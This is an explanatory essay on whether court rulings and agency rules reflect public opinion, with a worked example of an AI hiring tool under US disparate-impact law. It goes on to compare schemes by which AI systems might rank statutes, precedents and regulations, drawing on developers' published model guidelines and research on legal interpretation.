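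Sometimes public opinion moves toward a ruling after the Court issues it. When the Court struck down bans on interracial marriage in 1967, most Americans disapproved of such marriages. Gallup found that 20 percent approved in 1968 and 94 percent in 2021. Grossmann reports in *Will Supreme Court opinions provoke public backlash* that the political scientist Joseph Ura has found that opinion tends to move against the Court's rulings, but only for a while. An old ruling that matches present opinion therefore does not show that the judges followed the public.

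The public tolerates many decisions it has not endorsed, which is a more serious problem for anyone trying to learn values from rulings. Primus (2010), in *Public Consensus as Constitutional Authority*, points out that on some issues each side has more than 40 percent support, so the Court can rule either way without much risk. On others, such as how much power Congress may delegate to agencies, most people have no view at all. In both situations, public opinion does little to constrain the Court. If the Court had decided *Consumers' Research* the other way, few voters would have noticed, so the actual decision is almost no evidence of what they wanted.

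### Asking the public about the Court's cases

The most direct test is to ask people how they would decide the cases. Jessee, Malhotra and Sen (2022), in *A decade-long longitudinal survey*, did this in April of 2010, 2020 and 2021. Each time, they asked between 1,500 and about 2,200 adults how the Court should rule in 10 to 12 prominent cases and how they expected it to rule. The three surveys covered 32 cases in all.

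The questions were about policy rather than legal doctrine. A later poll in the series, published by YouGov (2023), asked whether private colleges should be able to use race as a factor in admissions, and 69 percent said they should not. The Court ruled that way two months later.

Jessee and his colleagues treated each respondent as an extra judge voting on the same cases as the justices. They then estimated everyone's position on a single line from liberal to conservative, using this formula:

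chance of taking the Court's side in a case = Φ(β × x − α)

Here x is the person's position on the line, β measures how strongly the case divides liberals from conservatives, and α is higher when the Court's side is less popular overall. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. If β is 1 and α is 0, a person at position 0 has a 50 percent chance of agreeing with the Court, and a person at position 1 has an 84 percent chance. The researchers set the average respondent at 0 in each survey and made one unit equal to one standard deviation, a measure of how widely respondents were spread. They placed the Court on the same line by counting its majority decisions as the votes of one more judge.

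In 2010 and 2020 the Court was almost exactly at the position of the average American. In 2021 it was at 0.73, close to the average Republican and to the right of roughly three-quarters of Americans. Between the 2020 and 2021 surveys, Amy Coney Barrett replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, which made Brett Kavanaugh the median justice instead of John Roberts.

Bostock was among the cases in the 2020 survey. Before the ruling, 83 percent of respondents, and 75 percent of Republicans, said it should be illegal to fire someone for their sexual orientation. The Court's decision was therefore good evidence of public opinion on that question, even though Congress had never voted for the rule.

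The jump in 2021 is large, and leaving out any single case barely changed the results. But the researchers reset the scale for each survey, so their figures measure the gap between the Court and the public, not how far either moved. They also chose well-known cases that ordinary people could understand. The same test would not work for a dispute about federal jurisdiction, because most respondents would be guessing.

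### Results since 2021

The gap has since narrowed and widened again. Malhotra told Wake Up To Politics (*The Supreme Court Is The Median Voter*, 2025) that the Court was to the right of the public on several major cases in its 2021 and 2022 terms, including the one that ended the right to abortion. It then moved closer to the centre, and in 2025 the outcome matched majority opinion in every major case the researchers had asked about. FiftyPlusOne's *Major Supreme Court decisions this term are underwater with Americans* (2026) reports that in 2026 a majority agreed with the Court in only six of 14 cases, and that average agreement was 48 percent.

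An AI system that assumed most Americans agreed with each ruling would have been right about every case in the 2025 survey but wrong about more than half in the next. With so few cases a year, some of that change may be due to chance. Justices also choose nearly all the cases they hear, and Malhotra suspects that they favour cases in which their likely ruling will be popular. If so, high agreement in a given year is weak evidence that the public agrees with the thousands of older precedents still in force.

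The Marquette Law School Poll (2026) found a much closer match between the Court's rulings and public opinion in 2026 than the academic survey did. In July, majorities favoured 11 of 13 recent rulings. The poll covered a somewhat different set of cases and took place after the Court had decided them, whereas the academic survey took place in the spring.

The wording of a poll question also affects the result. In the Marquette poll, 61 percent favoured a ruling that federal law may not ban a drug user from having a gun. That same month, YouGov (2026) found that 79 percent thought people addicted to drugs should not be allowed to buy firearms. People may sincerely hold both views, because not every drug user is an addict, and the ruling did not stop the government from blocking sales to addicts. But someone who saw only one of these polls could badly misjudge how the public felt about the case.

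Approval of the Court is a poor measure of whether the public agrees with its rulings. *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low* (Jones, 2026) reports that Gallup found 33 percent approval in July 2026, the lowest in its 26-year record. The Marquette poll found 47 percent approval that month, and most respondents still favoured most of the rulings.

### How averages hide disagreement

A court can match public opinion on average and still disagree with the public on every issue. Suppose it decides ten cases, five more liberally than most people want and five more conservatively. The differences could cancel out, leaving the court's average position the same as the public's even though a majority disliked each ruling. An AI system could not use that average to infer what people think about any one of the ten issues.

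Majority support can also conceal a deep division between the parties, as some of the Marquette figures show.

| Ruling in the 2025–26 term | All adults in favour | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on police access to phone location data | 81% | 81% | 87% |
| President may not remove a Federal Reserve governor | 70% | 51% | 91% |
| No tariffs under the emergency powers law | 66% | 39% | 92% |
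| States may ban transgender athletes from women's sports | 65% | 80% | 49% |
| Birthright citizenship upheld | 63% | 40% | 87% |
| Restrictions on asylum seekers allowed | 51% | 81% | 22% |

The phone ruling reflects a value most Americans share. The asylum ruling has majority support too, but a slightly different sample could have reversed the poll result, and the two parties' supporters disagree about the ruling.

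Some of the opinions are also weakly held. Slaughter concerned the president's power to remove the heads of independent agencies. Of those polled, 49 percent favoured the ruling and 51 percent opposed it, but 37 percent had heard nothing about it.

### What researchers know about agencies

There is much less evidence on agencies, and most of it concerns officials rather than the rules they write. In 2008 the political scientists Joshua Clinton and David Lewis combined experts' ratings of 82 federal agencies. The combined ratings were conservative for military departments and liberal for agencies such as the EPA. In 2012 they and three colleagues published a more direct comparison. They asked federal executives how they would have voted on bills before Congress, and used the answers to place agencies on the same scale as legislators and the president.

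Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu (2023) matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. The partisan make-up of political appointees changed with the president's party, but that of career civil servants did not, so many officials worked under leaders from the other party.

These studies do not show whether a particular regulation is popular. A liberal official may write a rule that conservatives like, and any official must follow the statute and the instructions of the agency's leaders. The studies also compare officials with politicians or parties, not with the public's views on the rules.

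Surveys on particular rules are scattered. Two of the 2025 Supreme Court questions concerned agencies. 75 percent of respondents thought the federal government should be able to regulate "ghost guns" assembled from kits, and 65 percent supported the FDA's power to ban flavoured vapes. Both majorities agreed with what the agencies had done. In 2017 the University of Maryland gave registered voters arguments for and against repealing the net neutrality rules, and 83 percent opposed repeal, but the FCC repealed the rules the same month.

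Pollsters ask about agency rules that people are already arguing about, and rarely about the thousands of others. The people and businesses who comment on proposed rules are not a representative sample of the public either, so nobody can reliably estimate how often regulations match public opinion.

### Whether matching opinion is the right test

Many lawyers would say that a court should not try to match public opinion. In *Defending the Majoritarian Court*, Amanda Frost largely accepts Friedman's history but asks why a country should give judges life tenure if they end up following the majority. Friedman shared the worry. During the Second World War the government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, from their homes on the West Coast. When Gallup asked in 1942 whether they should be allowed to return after the war, 48 percent said no and 34 percent said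 yes. In Korematsu v. United States (1944), the Court upheld their exclusion. The ruling matched public hostility and is now one of the most condemned in the Court's history.

The public also seems to want judges to have some independence from public opinion. Verasight's *Where Americans land on the Supreme Court's power* (June 2026) found that 55 percent thought the Court should have the right to say what the Constitution means even when most people disagree, while about 21 percent thought it should not.

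Courts are supposed to protect minorities, but they have not always done so. Dahl found that by 1957 the Supreme Court had never struck down a federal law under the First Amendment. In about 15 cases, it had used other parts of the Constitution to protect people with more power, such as slaveholders and employers, at the expense of people with less. A ruling's unpopularity therefore does not show whether it protects a minority's rights or another group's privileges.

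The objection matters only if an AI system treats law as evidence of what people want. A system that treats law as a constraint must obey unpopular rulings too. Courts that are better at resisting majorities when they should are less reliable guides to majority opinion. A developer who wants to know what most people think about a constitutional dispute should use several well-worded polls if they exist. If there are none, often because few people have thought about the issue, the ruling is unlikely to reveal a public view either.

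Agencies raise a similar difficulty because they are supposed to know things that the public does not. A survey about the exact limit on ozone, for example, would mostly record guesses, though people can say how much they care about clean air and what they would give up for it. The EPA's limit is evidence of what its officials thought the Clean Air Act required, and Congress set the Act's goal.

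## A worked case: an AI hiring tool and the disparate-impact rule

Courts, agencies, Congress and presidents have all shaped the American rule on disparate impact, which makes it a good test of the views described so far. Under this rule, an employer is liable for a practice that treats everyone alike but screens out one group more than another, unless the business needs it. Parsons Behle & Latimer's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) uses the example of a requirement that workers be able to lift 100 pounds. This may exclude more women than men, so it is lawful only if the job calls for it, as moving furniture probably does and working as a bank teller does not.

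Suppose a company uses an AI tool to screen applicants for jobs at a call centre. The tool has no information about anyone's sex, but it rejects many people who have recently spent more than six months out of work. The company has a little evidence for this rule, since its records show that people with such gaps take two days longer to train on average. The tool passes 100 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women, because more of the women have taken time off to care for children.

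### Title VII and Griggs

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also forbids them to classify workers in ways that would "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities for those reasons. But it allows ability tests that are not "designed, intended or used to discriminate". As passed in 1964, the Act did not mention disparate impact.

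The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which Title VII created, soon began to treat unjustified disparate impact as unlawful. The Supreme Court agreed in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). Duke Power had confined Black workers at a North Carolina plant to the lowest-paid department. On the day Title VII took effect, the company added written tests to the high school diploma it already required for better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of its Black men.

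The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the justices held unanimously that good intentions were not enough and that the company had to show its requirements were related to job performance. They gave "great deference" to the EEOC's view. The rule therefore began with an agency and became binding through a court. Congress amended Title VII the next year, and its committees approved of Griggs in their reports. That approval is better evidence of consent than silence would have been.

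### The four-fifths test

In 1978 the EEOC, the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, officials compare each group's pass rate with that of the most successful group. They generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of disparate impact. For the call-centre tool:

- Men's pass rate: 100 ÷ 200 = 50 percent
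- Women's pass rate: 70 ÷ 200 = 35 percent
- Ratio: 35 ÷ 50 = 0.70

The tool fails the test. To reach 0.80, it would have had to pass 80 women, ten more than it did.

The ratio is only a rule of thumb because it ignores how many people applied. If men and women had the same chance of passing, a gap this large would appear in only about one in 400 groups of this size. A company that passed 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women would also have a ratio of 0.70, but that could easily be luck. The Guidelines let officials overlook a low ratio when the numbers are small, and pursue a higher one when the numbers are large enough to rule out chance.

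An employer that fails the test can still defend its practice by validating it, usually by showing that the scores predict job performance. The Guidelines also lack the force of law, even though they appear in the Code of Federal Regulations, because Congress never gave the EEOC power to issue regulations on what counts as discrimination under Title VII.

### Wards Cove and the Civil Rights Act of 1991

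Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio (1989) concerned Alaskan salmon canneries where most of the unskilled workers were Filipino or Alaska Native and most of the workers in better jobs were white. The Supreme Court, by five votes to four, made disparate-impact cases harder for workers to win. Workers had to identify the particular practice that caused the disparity. The employer then only had to produce evidence of a business justification, and the workers had to persuade the court that the practice did not significantly serve a legitimate business goal.

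In 1990 both houses of Congress passed a bill to reverse much of this. President George H. W. Bush vetoed it, arguing that employers would adopt quotas to avoid lawsuits. The Senate voted 66 to 34 to override him, one vote short. Wards Cove remained the law for another year although a majority in each house had voted against it. Congress then negotiated the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which passed the Senate 93 to 5 and the House 381 to 38, and Bush signed it.

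The 1991 Act wrote disparate impact into Title VII. A case now has three steps:

1. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative that would work as well with less impact.

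Congress kept the requirement to identify a particular practice but made an exception for decision-making processes whose parts cannot be separated for analysis. That exception could matter for an AI tool that combines hundreds of factors into one score.

The two sides could not agree on a definition of "business necessity", so Congress declared that it was adopting the concept from Griggs and the Court's other decisions before Wards Cove. A lawyer therefore has to read those precedents to know what the statute requires. But because Congress codified the rule, the rule gained the democratic credentials of a statute.

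### Housing and Inclusive Communities

Congress did less for disparate impact in housing. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 does not mention it either. By 1988, nine federal appeals courts had held that the Act covered it, and none had disagreed. Congress amended the Act that year without rejecting those rulings, and added exemptions that would make little sense if the Act covered only intentional discrimination. One allows landlords to turn away people convicted of making or selling drugs.

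In Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project (2015), the Supreme Court relied partly on those amendments when it held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. Members of Congress voted on the exemptions, but these are weaker evidence of consent than the 1991 Act, which states the rule outright. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the exemptions were a compromise between legislators who disagreed about whether the Fair Housing Act covered disparate impact.

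The Court also limited the rule it had accepted. It warned that liability based on statistics alone might lead developers and officials to adopt racial quotas, which would raise "serious constitutional questions". The Trump administration now relies on that warning.

### The retreat since 2025

In April 2025 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to end the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), the order directed agencies to give such cases low priority. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close nearly all pending disparate-impact complaints, which left workers to sue for themselves. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed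 removing disparate impact from its rules against discrimination in lending.

Trump had also changed who runs the EEOC. *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority*, in Today's General Counsel, reports that he removed two Democratic commissioners, which left the agency without a quorum for much of 2025, until he appointed a second Republican. The Supreme Court endorsed this kind of presidential control in Trump v. Slaughter.

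The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, then asked the Justice Department whether the agency's approach was constitutional. On June 9, 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, said it was not. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), argues that almost every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so employers who fear lawsuits will start making decisions by race. In the office's view, the government may not push employers to discriminate in ways that the Constitution forbids for the government itself.

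Its main example is Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who lost their chance of promotion. The case shows that the fear of such suits is real, but New Haven lost because it lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable.

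The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination. An employer would only need to show that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. The office also complains that the Guidelines require too much paperwork, including 34 "essential" items for one kind of validation study.

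The complaint about paperwork is fair, but the lenient test for employers is hard to reconcile with the 1991 Act. The test is looser than the one in Wards Cove, which Congress passed the Act partly to reject. The office writes that Congress "acquiesced" in Griggs in 1991, but Congress enacted the rule in its own words. The office has better support in recent cases, especially Louisiana v. Callais (2026), in which the Supreme Court read the Voting Rights Act's ban on discriminatory results as requiring a strong inference of intent. The Court might read Title VII the same way. If it did so because the Constitution required it, Congress could not restore the old rule by ordinary statute.

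More withdrawals followed the opinion:

- In July the federal personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.
- In August the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, saying they exceeded its authority, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports.
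- In October the EEOC withdrew guidance from 2012 that had warned employers about rejecting people because of criminal records.

The EEOC also plans to withdraw the Guidelines in November 2026 without taking public comments, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October the agency had sent the plan to the White House for review.

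### Changes in law and changes in enforcement

Some of these steps changed the law, while others changed only what federal officials will do about it, depending on where the rule came from.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by schools, hospitals and others that receive federal money. Congress never added disparate impact to Title VI, so only agency regulations applied the rule to these recipients. When the Justice Department withdrew its Title VI disparate-impact rule in December 2025, it changed the law for the recipients it funds. The Education Department did the same for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

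In private employment the rule is in the statute, which neither a president nor an agency can repeal. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion binds only the EEOC. Applicants can still sue, although they must first file a complaint with the agency. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that state-law claims survive.

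Weaker enforcement can still make a right less useful. A rejected applicant can't see the pass rates for 400 people. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the annual reports in which employers list their workers by race and sex, arguing that the burden outweighs the benefit. The vote was 2–1, and Seyfarth, a law firm, reports that the dissenting commissioner defended the data as a way to find disparate impact. The reports don't show who applied, so they could not prove a case against the call-centre tool, but they can help identify employers to investigate.

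Some states have moved the other way. California's Civil Rights Council, whose members the governor appoints, issued regulations on automated hiring decisions that took effect in October 2025. They confirm that the state's ban on disparate impact covers such tools, make an employer's testing for bias relevant to its defence, and require employers to keep the tools' data for four years. In Illinois, the legislature itself passed a statute, in force since January 2026, that forbids employers to use AI that discriminates in effect against protected groups.

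### Mobley v. Workday

The main test of these rules for AI is a private lawsuit. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that its screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

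In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims proceed. She held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. The EEOC, then under Joe Biden, had filed a brief supporting Mobley on that point. In 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

The case continued after the federal government changed sides on disparate impact. In June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The suit also includes claims of disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). At a hearing in June, the judge called Workday's argument that the state's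 civil rights laws did not apply "odd" (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

These rulings concern which claims may go forward, not whether the software discriminated. But they show the risk of treating federal enforcement policy as the law. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age discrimination out of its opinion, so even a court that accepted the opinion could let the age claim continue.

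### What the tool should do at four dates

A clerk with a checklist could have applied the same gap rule in 1972, before AI hiring tools existed. The table gives the likely answer if the tool obeys all valid law, only statutes, or whatever the current federal administration enforces. "Drop" means the tool should stop using the gap rule unless the company finds better evidence for it.

| Date | All valid law | Only statutes | Current federal enforcement |
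|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Drop | Unclear | Drop |
| 1990 | Probably keep | Unclear | Drop |
| 1992 | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| 2026 | Drop | Drop | Keep |

Griggs was binding in 1972, and two extra days of training would probably not have justified rejecting so many women. A tool that obeyed only statutes would have had to decide for itself what "because of" sex meant. It could have read the phrase as covering only intentional discrimination, as the Office of Legal Counsel does, or as covering effects too, as all the justices in Griggs did.

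The relevant words of Title VII were the same in 1990, but Wards Cove had changed their legal effect. The training records might have been enough, unless applicants could point to an equally good alternative. The Guidelines still called for validation, so a tool that followed the agencies would have been stricter than the courts required. Wards Cove did not reflect what elected representatives wanted, since both houses of Congress voted to reverse it that year.

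By 1992 all three approaches led to the same result, because Congress had enacted the rule and the agencies still enforced it. But even a tool that followed only statutes would have needed Griggs and later cases to work out what business necessity meant.

In 2026 the approaches lead to different answers again. Saving two days of training is a rational reason for the gap rule, so the EEOC would probably not object to it. The 1991 Act still requires more than a rational reason, unless the courts adopt the administration's reading. Trump's election gives his enforcement policy some democratic support, and he can ask Congress to repeal the Act. Until Congress repeals it, following his policy instead of the statute means preferring one elected official's order to a law that both houses passed and an earlier president signed.

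State law causes further differences. A tool that obeyed only statutes would follow the Illinois law but could violate parts of California's regulations, for example by keeping job applications and deleting the scores. An instruction to follow "the current administration" would be ambiguous, because California officials still enforce a rule that federal officials have abandoned.

### Where the approaches agree

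The approaches disagree more about what the company must do than about what it may do. Federal policy doesn't require the company to reject applicants with employment gaps. It could instead use a short test of job skills, chosen before anyone applies because it predicts performance at least as well as employment gaps do. If the test also passes more women, it should satisfy Griggs, the 1991 Act and California's regulations. The timing matters because in Ricci the Supreme Court distinguished designing a fair test in advance from throwing out results afterwards. The Office of Legal Counsel regards even a neutral practice as discrimination if the employer adopts it to change the racial balance, so the company should be able to show that it chose the test for what it measures.

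None of the approaches would now let the tool lower the pass mark for women. The 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race or sex, and the Trump administration also opposes such preferences. An AI system instructed only to meet the agencies' four-fifths rule of thumb could easily break the statute by passing the ten highest-scoring women among those rejected, which would raise the ratio to exactly 0.80.

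## How an AI system could weigh statutes, precedents and regulations

In 2026 the hiring tool's answer depended on which law its developer told it to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how their models should behave. These documents mention law but do not rank statutes, precedents and regulations, so a model has to work out for itself what to do when these conflict.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models about law

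OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root-level rules come first, and no developer or user can override them. Most of these rules are prohibitions, meant to stop models from causing physical harm or violating laws, among other things. An edition from earlier that year, which *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises, included a top-level rule to "comply with applicable laws".

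In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the order of authority had not changed, but that OpenAI now gave more emphasis to "violating applicable laws" when explaining what root-level rules are for.

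A precedent or regulation in force is as applicable as a statute, so OpenAI's wording fits the view that all valid law has the same authority. The wording gives no guidance when two laws conflict. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI told models to do nothing if two root-level principles conflicted, but inaction can be illegal, for example when a company's tax return is due.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment. The rule of law is one of many values that Claude should weigh when a request could cause harm. Claude should also follow relevant laws as a conscientious professional would. Businesses may not use it for clearly illegal acts against their own customers, such as unlawful discrimination. But Anthropic wants conscience to act as a backstop in case the law permits something terrible or changes for the worse.

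Anthropic also gives Claude questions for judging attempts to gain power, such as whether the people involved use a fair process and remain accountable to voters or courts. These questions resemble the tests of democratic credentials, but Claude isn't supposed to use them to decide how much weight an ordinary regulation deserves.

Kolt and colleagues list five decisions that a developer must make to align an AI system with law: the jurisdiction, the areas of law, the method of interpretation, how certain compliance must be, and how to enforce it. The list does not include which kind of lawmaker the system should follow, such as a legislature, a court or an agency. A developer could choose American employment law and a textualist method and still not have decided what the system should do when an agency and a court disagree.

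Developers also have to decide what it means for software to break the law, since the law places duties on people and companies. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) describes one possible test, which is whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. O'Keefe would rather have the law give AI agents duties of their own, partly because they may do things no human can, such as copying themselves. The comparison to humans also fails for a law that applies only to AI, because no human could violate it.

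### Using legal methods to make rules clearer

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tests whether legal methods can make AI rules less ambiguous. It studies Constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses against written principles and the developer uses those judgments for training. If the principles are vague, the judgments may be inconsistent.

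The researchers adapted 56 principles from one of Claude's earlier constitutions and asked five AI models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a principle about equality and protection against discrimination, the figure was above 85 percent.

They measured disagreement as entropy:

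D = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of judges who give answer y. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is 0 when five judges all agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

For the first remedy, the researchers wrote 12 instructions for the judges based on canons of construction, the rules of thumb that lawyers use to interpret statutes. One was to read a principle narrowly, much as a textualist would, and another was to read it broadly, in light of its purpose. The other ten came from more specific canons. The researchers tested the instructions on 5,000 conversations, using the five principles that had caused the most disagreement. Judges given no instruction disagreed the most or nearly the most, but the best instruction varied by principle. Many of the canons helped with a principle about not making assumptions about the user, while only a few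 helped with one about wanting only humanity's benefit.

The second remedy resembles an agency writing detailed regulations under a vague statute. One model imitates 12 interpreters who each apply a principle differently, and another program rewrites the principle until they disagree less. The general version of this remedy is to find the rules that minimise the worst disagreement in any situation, with a penalty for undesirable features such as excessive length. He and colleagues report that both remedies made judgments significantly more consistent.

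Consistency is useful, but five judges can agree on a bad reading. The second remedy also lets a developer settle what a rule means, as an agency can, but without the limits placed on an agency. The EPA must stay within the Clean Air Act, answer significant comments and defend its rule in court. None of these limits applies to a program that rewrites AI principles, and it could make a principle clearer by removing the part its supporters cared about most. The researchers recognise that AI rulemaking lacks the elections, judicial review and public records that help make legal rulemaking accountable.

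### Learning from cases

Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares AI models with judges. A judge looks for patterns in precedents, and a model relies on patterns in its training data. When those patterns support several answers, both need another way to choose. Caputo relates Constitutional AI to Dworkin's view that judges should look for the principles behind the law. He relates a rival technique, in which models reason from a collection of decided cases, to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that judges work mainly by analogy.

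*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo 2024) uses the philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles or an ambulance. Each decision settles one such question and makes the next easier to settle. Sunstein points out that people can agree on a decision while disagreeing about the reasons for it.

Caputo suggests using this to improve public consultations about AI. People now vote on vague principles such as fairness. Instead, they could use a language model to see examples of a principle in practice and pick the ones that match what they meant. Two people who chose different principles might agree on most of the examples. Caputo leaves open how much weight each decision should have against the others and notes that the proposal still needs testing.

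On this account, cases give specific content to a general rule made by a democratic authority. This is a reasonable defence of precedents that interpret statutes, but a weaker defence of common law, because no legislature had made the rule in MacPherson before the judges did.

Precedents also help answer an objection to law-following AI. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that a system aligned to the letter of the law may look for loopholes, while one aligned to its spirit must judge what the law is for, which brings back the disputes about values that law was supposed to avoid. But courts have often already settled what a statute is for, so a system that follows precedent does not have to judge this from scratch. The objection remains serious in new situations with no close precedent.

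### Four schemes

The simplest scheme ranks sources as the legal system does, which is how lawyers rank them. In the United States the Constitution comes first, then federal statutes, then federal regulations. Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. A court's interpretation of a text has the same rank as the text until a later law or ruling changes that interpretation. The other three schemes below are hypothetical, built from the arguments about democratic credentials to see where those arguments lead.

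The legal ranking works well when a pregnant warehouse worker asks for lighter duties. The Pregnant Workers Fairness Act gives her a stronger claim than the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling did, and a newer statute outranks a court's reading of an older one. The ranking works badly for a Colorado shop that sells recreational marijuana. The state licenses and taxes the shop, and federal prosecutors have mostly left such businesses alone, but every sale breaks the federal Controlled Substances Act. An AI system that strictly followed the ranking would refuse to order the shop's stock.

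A second scheme puts statutes first and discounts everything else, because elected legislators voted only on the statutes. This would have helped importers in 2025. A system that gave little weight to the president's claim that the emergency powers law let him impose tariffs would have found that the law never mentions them, and could have advised importers to pay but preserve their right to a refund.

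Discounting law with weaker democratic credentials is dangerous when the system is deciding whether to obey it. Suppose a trucking company's AI agent will give up $10,000 of the company's money to avoid breaking a statute, but only $5,000 to avoid breaking a regulation. Letting a driver exceed the federal limit on driving hours would save $7,000. The agent would obey the limit if Congress had written it, but breaks it because an agency did, even though the driver would be just as tired in either case.

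A third scheme scores each rule by signs of public consent, such as whether the legislature re-enacted it, how the agency dealt with comments, and how easily elected officials could reverse it. It captures differences that the other schemes miss. Girouard, the ruling on citizenship for religious objectors, would have scored low in 1946, because it went against a recent re-enactment, and high from 1950, when Congress codified it.

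The total scores depend heavily on how the developer weights the signs. Suppose a precedent gets 8 out of 10 for re-enactment, 0 for public comment and 4 for ease of reversal, while a regulation gets 0, 9 and 6. With equal weights, the regulation scores higher, 15 to 12. If re-enactment counts double, the precedent scores higher, 20 to 15. No election or court has settled the weights, so the developer would be deciding which law prevails.

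Consent scoring can fail badly. Texas v. Johnson, which protected flag burning as political expression, would score low on nearly every sign of consent. A police department's AI system that used the scores to decide what to obey might help officers arrest someone for burning a flag in protest.

Under the last scheme, an AI system obeys all valid law, following the legal ranking, but treats only well-endorsed law as evidence of the public's values. A law might count as well endorsed if legislators debated and repeatedly re-enacted it, or if good polls show lasting support. The police department's system would treat Texas v. Johnson as binding without concluding that most residents approve of burning flags.

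An AI system that obeyed all valid law would have failed Japanese Americans in 1942 by helping to exclude them from the West Coast. The president authorised the army to exclude them, Congress made it a crime to defy the army's orders, and the Supreme Court later upheld the exclusion. The system might even have counted the policy as well endorsed, since hardly anyone in Congress opposed the statute and much of the public was hostile to Japanese Americans.

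No ranking of statutes, precedents and regulations would have solved that problem, because all three branches agreed. Kolt and colleagues' idea of law as a lower bound on good conduct is a better answer. The law seldom requires a private company's software to help the government, so a developer can usually add its own moral limits without telling the system to break the law.

### Four hard cases

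The legal ranking and the last scheme give the same instructions about what to obey, so the table puts them together.

| Situation | Legal ranking, or obey all valid law | Statutes first | Consent scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulation is under challenge | Obey it unless a court has blocked it for this user | Obey it only if the system thinks the statute supports it | Depends on the comment record and the weights |
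| Appeals courts disagree | Follow the court with authority over the place concerned | Apply the system's own reading everywhere | Little help, since neither ruling may have clear public consent |
| A court overruled a precedent after training | Follow the new ruling | Follow the statute as the system reads it | May overrate the old precedent because it lasted so long |
| The president's reading of a statute is said to control | Follow it unless a court ruling or clear statute conflicts | Follow the system's own reading | Depends on how much an election counts |

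A regulation's status can change several times during litigation. The FTC issued its ban on noncompete agreements in April 2024, to take effect on September 4. On July 3 a federal judge in Texas blocked it, but only for the company and business groups that had sued. On July 23 a federal judge in Pennsylvania refused to block it and found that the FTC probably had the power to issue it. On August 20 the Texas judge set it aside for everyone.

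An AI system drafting employment contracts in early August would have had to find out whether its user was one of the parties in Texas. For most other employers, a sensible draft would have worked whichever side won, perhaps by using a confidentiality clause in place of a noncompete. Two federal judges had studied the same statute and disagreed, so a system would have needed unusually good grounds to be confident in its own reading.

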